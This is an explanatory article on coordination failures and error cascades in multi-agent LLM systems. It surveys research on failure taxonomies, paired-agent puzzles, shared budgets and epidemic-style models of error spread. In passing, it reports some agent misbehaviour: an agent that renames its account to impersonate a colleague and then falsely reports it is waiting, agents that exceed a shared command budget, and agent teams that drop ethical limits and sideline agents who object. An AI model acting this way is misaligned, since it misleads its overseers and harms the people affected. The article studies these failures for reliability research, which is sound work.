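# Coordination failures and error cascades in multi-agent LLM systems, and the defences of protocol verification and redundancy

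## What a multi-agent LLM system is, and how faults in it are described

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more agents, each a large language model (LLM) with instructions and tools, work on one task by exchanging messages or changing shared files. People use such systems to answer research questions from the web, write and test software, and handle routine office work. A system can fail because one agent cannot do its part, or because two agents wait for each other even though every agent can do its part.

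### From a model to a team of agents

A language model on its own does one thing: it reads text and predicts what comes next. An agent is that model inside a loop of ordinary software, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding. The harness hands the model its instructions and the record of the run so far. The model writes out an action, say a web search or a command in a terminal, and the harness carries the action out and appends the result to the record. Then the loop starts again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of it as

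*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

where *h* is the record, *a* the action, *o* what the agent observes in return, and ⊕ means "append". When the record outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once, the harness cuts it. The formula looks trivial, but it explains a good deal of what goes wrong. Apart from what the model learned in training, the record is all the agent has to go on. Once a false statement stands in it, later actions start from that statement until something contradicts or removes it.

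A designer makes several agents into a system by giving them some access to one another's records, most obviously through messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a message as having a sender, a receiver, a task, a round number, a time and a content. The content is often ordinary prose, which is unusual for networked software. Conventional programs mostly exchange structured data, and the receiving program can reject a message that lacks a field. A prose message that has lost its most important sentence is still readable English, so the receiving agent may well continue working from it. Agents can also be connected through shared state, such as a folder of code, a database or a common memory file. One agent can write there and another can read it an hour later without any message passing between them.

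Many systems add an orchestrator, an agent or plain program that hands out the work and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it to memory, in case its record grows past 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the harness cuts it. It then creates subagents, gives each a part of the question, and waits. Each subagent searches the web in its own loop and sends back what it found. The lead agent then creates more subagents or passes the findings to a final agent, which adds the citations. The results depend heavily on how the lead agent words the assignments. In early versions an instruction could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent researched the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply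 chains of 2025.

Anthropic uses multiple agents because subagents can work at the same time, each has its own context window, and separate instructions and tools keep one line of search from steering the others. On the company's internal test, a team beat a single agent by 90.2%. However, Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from extra tokens rather than teamwork. For this reason, Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT gave single agents and teams the same token budget, and found that teams did better on some tasks and worse on others.

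An organisation can also end up with a multi-agent system without deciding to build one. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe how this can happen when departments automate one by one. To process a new employee, the personnel department's agent needs the IT department's agent to set up accounts and the finance department's agent to set up payroll.

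### Who can send messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies, and most real systems resemble one of them. In the table, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number of steps each may take. The last column gives roughly how many times the system has to run a model.

| Topology | Who can send to whom | How the answer comes about | Model calls |
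|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | Each worker to a collector, and to nobody else | The collector joins the outputs | *nk* |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator and each worker, in both directions | The orchestrator splits the task, reads what comes back, and may start another round (*r* rounds) | *rnk* |
| All-to-all discussion | Every agent to every other | The agents debate for *d* rounds and settle on an answer | *dnk* |
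| Hybrid | As with an orchestrator, plus some direct links between workers | The orchestrator combines results that workers have partly discussed among themselves | *rnk*, plus the exchanges between workers |

In the row for independent workers, the collector in Kim and colleagues' version joins the outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so a wrong output goes straight into the answer. An orchestrator can catch a wrong output before it reaches the answer, but its own mistakes reach every worker, and Reid and colleagues add that the workers generally see too little of the whole task to notice them. In an all-to-all discussion, each agent can see what the others have written, so it may object to a mistake or adopt it.

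A diagram of the links between agents does not show how they coordinate or whether they share a goal. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing who does what), and a system can have plenty of one and little of the other. The personnel, IT and finance agents do not share a single goal. Each has its own standing task, they interact only where their tasks overlap, and they may compete for the same resources. How far each topology spreads or contains errors varies with the task and has to be measured.

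### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "failure", "error" and "fault", which everyday English mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what someone judges to be the cause of the error.

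Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply these words to a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent a different colleague the question in a message addressed to Alex, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. The error was the false statement, now in the agent's record, that the question had reached Alex Turner. The failure came when the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and no server running.

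An error need not cause a failure. The system may never use the incorrect part of its state, may overwrite it before using it, or may have a second copy of the work that masks the error. Much of what engineers do about faults takes place after an error occurs and before it causes a failure.

The chain can also continue from one component to the next. When one component delivers a wrong result to another, the first component's failure is a fault for the second, and the sequence begins again there. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to an agent and the servers that provide its tools. A server that answers late or with wrong data has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the agent that called it. When the components are all agents, the result is an error cascade, in which one agent's error spreads to others, which accept it and build on it.

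Wang and colleagues point out that the old vocabulary needs care when applied to agents. A conventional integrity check can confirm that a sentence in an agent's record is intact, but the sentence may still be false. When an agent repeats a request, its model writes the request anew and may write a different one, whereas a conventional program can usually repeat it exactly. Restoring an agent to an earlier state also does not undo damage outside the agent. In the chat example, it would have removed the false statement from the agent's record but left the account renamed.

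The errors can also go unnoticed at first. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged messages between agents in 15,882 of the more than 29,000 runs in their study. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that something was wrong. The share was 76.2% when the damage removed part of a message's content, which is often harder to notice than the loss of a whole message.

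Annotators can disagree about which step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues examined the traces (the full records of messages and actions) of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Human annotators had already marked a decisive step in 88 of these runs, and in 37 of the 88 Wang and colleagues placed the fault earlier. Both may be right, because the humans marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure. In their analysis, the median fault occurred 18% of the way into the run, and the visible symptom appeared a further 67% of the run later. Their annotator was a language model, with one instance reading each trace, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The long delay between fault and symptom is more believable, since the human labels do not contradict it.

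### Two builders and an integrator

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task in which all of this can happen. Two agents, Builder A and Builder B, compile modules of one program, which means they turn source code into a form the machine can run. Both modules depend on a shared core library, and only one builder at a time may compile against it. Builder A also maintains a file of type definitions, which specify the kinds of data that parts of the program exchange, and Builder B depends on that file. A third agent, the integrator, links the modules into the finished program once both builders are done.

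The agents have three channels for messages and two locks, one for the library and one for the type file. Only one agent can hold each lock at a time, and any other agent that needs the resource waits until the holder releases it.

If Builder A holds the library and waits for the type file while Builder B holds the type file and waits for the library, neither can ever proceed, which is called deadlock. Builder A could also record in the type file that customer numbers are integers when some contain letters. Builder B would then compile against that definition, and the integrator would link a program that breaks on the first customer number with a letter in it. Or Builder B could misread its own assignment and write a module that computes the wrong thing, even though the library, the type file and every message were correct.

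The deadlock is a coordination failure. Each builder can do its own part, and each acted sensibly in taking its lock, but the fault lies in how those steps fit together. The wrong type definition starts an error cascade. It begins as an ordinary mistake by Builder A and becomes a problem for the whole system when Builder B builds on it. Builder B's misreading of its own assignment could have happened to an agent working alone, and no rule about locks or messages will fix it. All three faults leave the user without a working program, but they need entirely different remedies.

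### Safe agents in an unsafe collection

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." The deadlock shows this, because Builder A and Builder B each compile their own module when tested alone and get stuck only when run together, under some timings. Xia and colleagues note that a set of rules can succeed in every observed run and still stall under an untried order of events.

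Reid and colleagues' explanation is that each agent has only part of the information, that agents are poor judges of one another's reliability, and that an early misunderstanding can set the whole system on a course that is hard to change. Two of the six failure modes they list are directly relevant to attempts to fix such failures. Agents built on similar models may all go wrong on the same input, and agents in conversation may reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The report covers only agents controlled by one organisation, and mostly those that fail through incompetence rather than deception.

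It also makes the empirical claim that an agent typically accepts flawed input from another without question. Wang and colleagues' traces lend this some support. In 72% of their failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But the sample includes only failed runs, and runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected the error probably succeeded, so they were left out. The figures therefore describe how failures unfold but don't show how readily agents accept flawed input in general.

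A collection of agents can also be safer than its members. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several agents can correct for individual errors by voting or averaging their outputs. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault removal from fault tolerance, which means avoiding failures when faults are present. Defences for multi-agent systems include both kinds.

Protocol verification removes faults before the system runs. A designer specifies when each agent may send each message or take each lock, and a program searches the states these rules allow for deadlocks and other forbidden situations. With redundancy, several agents do the same work and the majority result stands, which helps as long as they do not all make the same mistake. In peer correction, agents check and criticise one another's work, in the hope that one of them catches the wrong type definition before the integrator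 links it. Agreement algorithms, which come from distributed computing, let a group settle on one value even when some members send false or contradictory messages.

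## Coordination failure: when each agent can do its part and the team still fails

A coordination failure, such as the deadlock between Builder A and Builder B, comes from how agents' actions or information fit together, not from any one agent's inability to do its part. Ruling out inability is the harder part, because you often can't tell from a trace alone whether an agent was incapable of doing better or lacked something that another agent had.

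A fairly clean way to test whether a team failed for lack of ability is to give a single agent, running the same model, all the information and tools the team had and have it do the whole task. If the agent usually succeeds where the team usually fails, ability was not the problem. If it also fails, the team may still have coordinated badly, but this comparison cannot show it. When a task is too large for one agent's context window, the best substitute is to give each agent correct inputs and see whether it can do its own part.

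Most published figures on how often agent teams fail come without this comparison, and that includes the best-known ones.

### Fourteen failure modes

Those figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. The study collected about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems. These include ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one phone or web service. Expert annotators read the traces without a prepared list of failure types, noted whatever went wrong, and then grouped their notes. Each annotator spent more than 20 hours on this.

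Three annotators independently applied the first draft of the list to five traces, and their agreement was low. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their disagreements, split and merged categories, and tried again on new traces, eventually reaching 0.88. Newcomers to the list might agree less, because these annotators had just spent about ten hours settling what its terms meant.

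The result was the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label traces with the taxonomy, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy. Using a model allowed the dataset to grow far beyond what people would read, and the public collection now holds 1,642 traces from seven systems.

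| Category | Examples of its failure modes | Share of labels, October 2025 | Share of labels, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a finished step; not knowing when to stop; disobeying the task's requirements | 44.2% | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; acting against one's own stated reasoning | 32.3% | 36.9% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking nothing, or checking wrongly | 23.5% | 21.3% |

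People quote both sets of shares, and a third set (37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%) appears in a diagram in the April version, probably left over from an earlier count. The April shares come from about 200 traces, while the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* uses more than 1,600. The researchers also renamed the first category, which used to be "specification issues". Each percentage is a share of all the labels assigned, and one run can receive several. Adding many runs of a system that tends to repeat itself will therefore raise the share for system design even if no system has changed. There is little reason to expect the same shares in other collections of traces.

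The same goes for the failure rates, which ranged from 41% for AG2 on competition mathematics to 86.7% for AppWorld. The systems faced different tests, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The systems also ran on GPT-4o and on Claude models up to the 3.7 generation. Those models are now far behind, so the rates are best treated as historical, while the list of failure modes remains more relevant.

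### A login that kept failing

One AppWorld trace illustrates the misalignment category. The supervisor needs contact details from the user's phone and tells the phone agent to log in with the user's email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username must be a phone number, but it doesn't tell the supervisor. It tries the email address anyway and gets an error. The supervisor never asks what the login requires, so the attempts continue and the task fails.

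Cemri and colleagues label this as information withholding. The test from the start of this section gives a similar result, at least in theory, because an agent with both the user's details and the documentation would have had every fact it needed. But the phone agent used the email address after reading that it was wrong, and a careless agent working alone might do the same. Settling the question would require the single-agent run, because the trace doesn't show what one agent would have done alone.

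Similar doubts apply to much of the category. Its largest failure mode, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, accounts for 13.2 of the 32.3 percentage points and can occur in a single agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which require at least two agents, together account for less than 3 points.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined the traces for cases in which one agent had clearly misjudged what another knew or needed. They began with 423 traces labelled as misalignment. In 258 of these, all from mathematics runs in AG2, the "other agent" was a program that executes code, so it had no knowledge or intentions to misjudge. They then coded 242 traces from the remaining systems, including further MetaGPT runs, and kept 39 as clear cases. In one, a supervisor worked with account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token,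 a failure much like the phone login example.

The 39 cases are a minimum, because Ishfaq and Melo rejected any case in which the better action was debatable, so that they could turn traces into exam questions with a definite answer. All but three of the cases come from MetaGPT. Still, the exercise shows that "inter-agent misalignment" in MAST is a much wider term than "coordination failure" as defined here, so 32.3% is not the share of failures due to coordination. That share could be lower or higher, since a flaw in the system's design can also leave capable agents working against each other.

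MAST also reflects the systems it came from, whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that keep their information private and work for different people. Three MAST modes, including repeating finished steps, have no counterpart in that list because each agent has its own record. The list also includes failures that MAST lacks, such as an agent never finding out that another has the capability it needs.

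### The same puzzle, whole and in halves

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, ran the missing comparison. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve, and cut each puzzle into two views so that neither view is enough. In a maze, for example, each agent sees only some of the walls. A single agent gets the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. In the paired version, two copies of the same model get one view each and exchange messages until one of them declares the work finished, up to a limit of 50 exchanges. A conventional program scores the answer from 0 to 1. The collaboration tax is then

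tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair)

where *s*(solo) is the average score of the single agent and *s*(pair) that of the pair, each over 50 runs.

The single agent and the pair use the same model and have the same total information, so the difference isolates the effect of dividing the puzzle. If the single agent made the best possible use of the full puzzle, the tax could never be negative, because the agent could do anything a pair could do with the two halves. Real models fall short of this, so a pair can do better than a single agent and make the tax negative.

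Sun and colleagues tested 11 models from seven providers, from small ones such as GPT-4.1-nano up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every model's score dropped furthest below its solo score on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about relations in a graph, and least on constraint puzzles such as seating plans. The drop was steadily smaller for more capable models, and the weakest lost about half of their solo score.

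To find where the conversations went wrong, the researchers had a model describe 700 failures in its own words, then grouped the descriptions and identified four points where a pair can fail.

- An agent states something that neither view supports. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed its walls with rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some other coordinates but left the walls alone, and the two then checked their route carefully against walls that were not there.
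- The agents never ask for what they lack. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with six clues each took turns announcing one clue per message. Neither asked the other for a specific fact, and they got 1 of 12 details right.
- They do not put the two views together before deciding. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents agreed on the first step through a maze, and one of them ended the conversation there.
- The receiving agent accepts an answer without working it out again.

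Two-thirds of the failed runs showed at least two of these. About one in eight showed none, so the list is incomplete. A language model also did this labelling. Its agreement with the majority of four human experts ranged from 0.51 on whether the receiver had recomputed the answer to 0.73 on whether the pair had combined their views.

Sun and colleagues then added four short instructions to the agents' prompt, one for each kind of breakdown. This closed 38.3% (±14.1 percentage points) of the gap between pair and solo performance. A lack of ability is hard to fix with four sentences, so at least this part of the loss looks like coordination failure. The estimates for individual puzzle families are much less certain. For relational puzzles, the figure is 41.4% (±38 points), which is compatible with almost no effect.

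In the original conversations, failure to combine the two views was the best predictor of a low score. Yet removing only the instruction to combine them hardly mattered (36.3% of the gap still closed), while removing only the instruction to recompute the partner's answer meant that just 9.9% of the gap closed. Perhaps an agent that recomputes an answer has to combine both views anyway.

More than half of the gap remained even with all four instructions. Sun and colleagues suspect that the limit of 50 exchanges accounts for some of it. Some models may also be bad at conversation, which raises a difficulty for the definition. If an agent's own part includes asking its partner for missing facts, then an agent that never asks has failed at its own part, and almost every coordination failure becomes an individual one. The definition is useful only if "its own part" means the piece of the task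 assigned to the agent, and whatever is needed to connect the pieces counts as coordination.

Pairs of different models scored somewhat higher than the average of the two models' scores, but lower than the better partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.73, against a baseline of 0.87 for Sonnet. The size of the loss is unclear because Sun and colleagues describe that baseline in one place as Sonnet working alone and in another as two Sonnets working together. These results come from pairs solving artificial puzzles, and larger teams doing office or programming work may well behave differently. But Ishfaq and Melo, reviewing earlier experiments with distributed information, also report that agents received each other's messages and often failed to combine the information in them.

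### Correct steps, wrong total

In the puzzles, at least one agent usually did something a careful colleague would object to. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Tote AI, looks at cases in which no agent did. A planner, an executor and a verifier share an allowance of 20 command runs. Each agent has a good reason for every run it makes, but no agent is in charge of the shared limit, so the team uses about three times its allowance.

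Heng ran this task five times, and the team went over its 20-command limit every time. When the agents could see the running total, they still went over in four runs of five. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team could not go over, and its average progress on the task did not fall. The extra commands therefore seem to have helped little, although five runs is a very small sample.

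Heng's aim is to say exactly when locally correct work can be globally wrong, and there are two conditions. One concerns missing information. Let *x* be a possible state of the world, *C*(*x*) the set of actions that are valid in it, and Ω(*x*) everything the team can observe between them. Several states may look the same to the team. A rule for choosing actions that is always right exists if and only if, for every observation *y*, the states that produce *y* have at least one valid action in common:

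⋂ *C*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* with Ω(*x*) = *y*.

A rule that depends only on the observation must take the same action in every state that looks like *y*, so that action has to be valid in all of them. Conversely, if the states in each such group share a valid action, the rule can pick it.

Suppose three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to a shared setting, and the log does not show the last event. Three different histories then produce the same log, and each leaves a different version in force. If the three are equally likely, an agent can name the right version at most one time in three. With *k* equally likely states that look the same to the agents, the best possible success rate is 1/*k*. Discussion does not help, because messages computed from what the agents have already seen add no new observation. In Heng's experiment, a model solved all 40 such tasks when it could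 see the last event. With the event hidden, longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes gave between 12 and 17 correct answers, which is about chance. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

That case is not a coordination failure by the single-agent test, because one agent with everything the team knew would also have failed. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A team that never had the fact needs another source of information, which better communication within the team will not supply.

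The other condition applies even when the agents together have all the information. Each agent holds part of the picture, and any two parts may agree where they overlap even though no single state of the world fits all of them. In Heng's example, the design agent records the length of a steel beam in metres, the fabrication agent in millimetres and the cost agent in inches. The conversion from millimetres to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4, so 1 m becomes 1,000 mm and then 40 inches, which converts back to 1.016 m.

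If any two of the agents check each other by converting a length and converting it back, they get the original number, because dividing by 25 and multiplying by 25 cancel out. The mistake appears only when someone converts the length through all three agents and back to the start. A team can therefore review every handoff and still order the wrong amount of steel. The overspent allowance is a similar failure, in which individually valid expenses add up to more than the allowance.

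The mathematics here is mostly a careful restatement of known results, as Heng acknowledges, but it is useful for showing what kind of check would catch a failure. When a rule applies to the whole team, as with a shared budget or a lock, some component, which can be ordinary software, has to track the whole team's state and refuse actions that break the rule.

### Will better models make this go away?

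Many of these failures look like mistakes a more capable model would avoid, such as the phone agent not mentioning the username and the maze pair not looking beyond the first step. If so, coordination failure is a temporary weakness of the models of 2024 and 2025.

Cemri and colleagues conjectured that stronger models alone would not remove the failures in MAST. They based this on research into human organisations, in which competent people fail together because the organisation is badly designed. In support, they found that changing ChatDev's design while keeping the same model raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points. This shows that design matters for a given model, but it provides little evidence about whether a much better model would still need the better design. They also noted that even the improved systems were far from reliable.

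Later data partly support the objection. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the tax fell with capability for every kind of puzzle. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than the same models working alone, but on the other puzzles even the top models still scored lower in pairs. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both date from 2025, so the tax is probably lower now than the published figures.

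A later post by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), written with IBM Research, offers some support for the same conclusion. On ITBench, a test of handling faults in computer systems, failed runs of the stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash, showed 2.6 MAST failure modes on average, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, ITBench is not designed to measure teamwork, so this is weak evidence about coordination.

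A better model still cannot act on a fact that nobody on the team has, and Heng's result on look-alike states holds for any model. It is less clear whether a better model would keep to the shared allowance. Agents that could see the count could in principle have stopped at 20, and a future model might do so reliably. But two agents may both read "19 used" and both use the last run, each acting correctly on what it saw. Only some rule about who goes first prevents this, and it has to be in place before the situation arises.

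The objection seems right about failures to ask, combine and recheck, which are matters of skill and are becoming less common, but wrong about shared limits, timing and missing facts, which come from how the system is arranged. Someone building a system today would do well to fix the arrangement first, because switching to a later model will not fix it.

### Teams that are good at the wrong thing

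In the failures described so far, the team did not complete its task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied teams that did the task better than a single agent but behaved worse. The work comes largely from Anthropic. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal in a situation modelled on a case in which a US agency had penalised a company. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans, modelled on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had paid a settlement over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

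With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. A grading model scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using rules adapted from Claude's published constitution, and single agents led the consultancy teams by 2.92 points. Some of that lead came from single agents refusing the work, which earns a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did address the client's request, the lead was still 2.27 points. Human raters who scored 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the gap, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's.

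If the system was only supposed to make a profit, nothing failed. It is a coordination failure if the system was also supposed to stay within ethical limits, because a single agent running the same model respected those limits better than the team did when it was given the whole assignment.

Shen and colleagues' explanation fits the second reading. Agents working on a narrow sub-problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole proposal, and agents that objected failed to change the outcome. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued with those who were willing. Much like the 20 command runs, the limits applied to everyone's work but no agent had the job of enforcing them, and adding reviewers alone did not solve the problem.

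Something did get lost between the agents in this study, so it is not a pure example of good coordination towards a bad end. In a purer example, the agents would all share the harmful aim, divide the work sensibly and carry it out, and a single agent with the same aim and information would do the same. That would not be a coordination failure by the definition used here. It would still be a failure by Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a departure from correct service, because the people responsible for the system would not want the result. A better protocol would only help the team reach that result sooner.

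## Error cascade: how one agent's mistake spreads

The type file gave customer numbers as integers. Builder A made a mistake about these numbers, and it reached the finished program because Builder B and the integrator built on it. Every lock and message worked correctly, so a better protocol would not have helped.

People use the term "cascading errors" for three different processes. In compounding, each step of a long task carries its own small chance of a new error. In propagation, a single error passes from one agent to the next, as it did from Builder A to Builder B. In false consensus, agents treat one another's copies of an error as confirmation. This would happen if the integrator saw integers in both the type file and Builder B's module and concluded that the definition must be right.

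### Many steps, each with a chance of error

If a task has *n* steps and each goes right with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability

success = *p*ⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of success, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. This is true even when one agent does all the steps, and dividing the work among several agents makes the odds worse only if the handoffs add more steps.

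This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, that nobody corrects an error, and that every step is necessary. The answer changes a lot when any of these assumptions is false, but people often quote the calculation as if it were a law about agents.

Suppose the errors are spread unevenly across runs. In half of them the task is easy and no step fails, and in the other half each step fails 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per step, but the success rate over 100 steps is now about 57%. Or suppose that a test after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and about 90% of runs succeed. This is why people who design long tasks put so much effort into checking each step, whether by a test or by a vote among several agents. Some steps may also be unnecessary. If two subagents in a research team look for the same fact, the team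 loses nothing when only one finds it.

The formula can also be too optimistic when *p* is measured on short tasks. Raising that *p* to the hundredth power assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 90, with a long and cluttered record, as at step 1.

### One error and its copies

*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a team as a line of agents and scores each agent's output for hallucination, meaning claims that have no basis. The score combines a comparison against reference texts with a language model's judgement, which gets more weight when there is little reference evidence. Comparing each agent's score with the previous agent's shows whether hallucination increases along the line. However, a rising score could mean that agents are repeating an old error or making new ones. To distinguish propagation from compounding, a researcher has to follow a particular false claim from one agent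 to the next.

False consensus is even harder to detect, because from outside it looks like justified agreement. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each agent judges such claims correctly 90% of the time. If three agents judge it independently and all agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 730. If one agent judged it and the other two copied its answer, the chance is 1 in 10, even though the three messages may read exactly the same.

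*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats shared mistakes among similar models and conformity in discussion as separate routes to false consensus. Reid and colleagues also listed both dangers. When agents make the same mistake independently, no error has spread between them, so this is not a cascade, although someone who sees only the final vote could not tell the difference. Conformity in discussion is a cascade, and it grows stronger because each agent that gives in makes the majority look larger to the rest.

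Errors can also spread through shared memory, though more slowly. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents may store an unverified claim and later retrieve it as a premise. By then, the claim may look like a document rather than another agent's guess.

More links between agents do not necessarily make error cascades worse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how dense connections give an error more paths to travel but also let good information arrive sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily agents adopt a false claim and how readily they drop it.

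### Treating an error like an infection

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a method borrowed from the study of epidemics. The model follows a single false claim through a network in which each agent is a node, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. An agent has adopted the claim if it asserts the claim or reaches a conclusion that would not hold without it. Quoting the claim in order to reject it does not count.

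Two numbers describe how the agents behave. The infection rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for whatever reason. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

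where the product ∏ runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that does not hold it yet, and which stays clean only if every one of its sources fails to pass the claim on. With β = 0.1 and four sources that all hold the claim, the chance of adopting it in one round is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The model counts four copies as four separate attempts at persuasion even if they all came from one agent, so repetition has much the same effect in it as it does in false consensus.

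While few agents hold the claim, the formula simplifies. Over time the spread changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round, so an error grows from a small beginning when

βλ > δ

The quantity λ is the spectral radius of the message graph, which is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom. It can also be found by repeated addition. Every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round its number becomes the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads. In the long run, λ is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round.

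With five agents that all read one another, each agent sums the numbers of the other four, so the numbers go 1, 4, 16 and λ = 4. In a star, a central agent and four outer agents read each other, but the outer agents do not read one another. In the first round, the central number goes from 1 to 4 while the outer numbers stay at 1. In the second, the central number stays at 4 and the outer numbers rise to 4. The numbers quadruple every two rounds, which is equivalent to doubling every round, so λ = 2.

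Suppose β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. In the star, βλ = 0.2, which is less than δ, so the error shrinks by about a tenth each round until it is gone. With all five agents linked, βλ = 0.4, and the error at first grows by about a tenth each round. Under the full formula, it levels off with each agent holding the claim about 22% of the time.

### The chain that should have been safe

The criterion fails for a strictly one-way chain, where an error at the top can travel to the bottom, as Builder A's did. The first agent reads nobody, so in the counting exercise its number becomes 0 after one round. The second agent's number becomes 0 a round later, and so on down the chain, which makes λ = 0. By the criterion, no error can grow in such a chain, however readily the agents accept what they read.

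Xie and colleagues' own data show the conflict. They tested a one-way chain of five agents, for which they estimated β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. Because λ is zero for this chain, the criterion compares 0 with 0.005 and predicts that the error will fade, but in the experiment the error reached 92% of the agents. They report distance from the threshold only for a star and an all-to-all group, where λ is not zero.

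The full formula works for chains, but the shortcut using λ does not. The shortcut describes long-run growth, and an error keeps growing in the long run only if a loop returns it to agents that already passed it on. In a chain, each agent is exposed once to its predecessor's belief, which is enough to carry an error down the chain if agents rarely drop a claim. So λ helps predict whether a group with communication loops will reinforce an error, but not how far an error will travel down a pipeline, which is how many teams of agents work.

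There are other reasons not to rely on the threshold. To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and checked whether other agents reproduced it exactly, over five rounds and 20 trials per topology. Nothing can contradict a meaningless codeword, so the low estimates of δ, between 0 and 0.025, are not surprising. Real errors sometimes clash with the evidence, and agents may drop them more often. The fit was close, but they got it by adjusting two parameters to match four points on a curve.

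β should also describe how susceptible the agents are, leaving λ to describe how they are connected. If that were so, β would be about the same in every topology. It was 0.37 in the all-to-all group, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. A designer therefore could not measure β in one arrangement and use it to predict what will happen in another, which is the main thing one would want such a model for. Perhaps an agent with one source relies on it more heavily than an agent with four.

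When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of real attacks, the average squared error was 0.029, which means it missed the observed spread by roughly 17 percentage points. They present the threshold as a "theoretical heuristic" rather than a calibrated prediction of risk, which seems right. The threshold is useful for understanding why loops are dangerous.

### Planting a false claim

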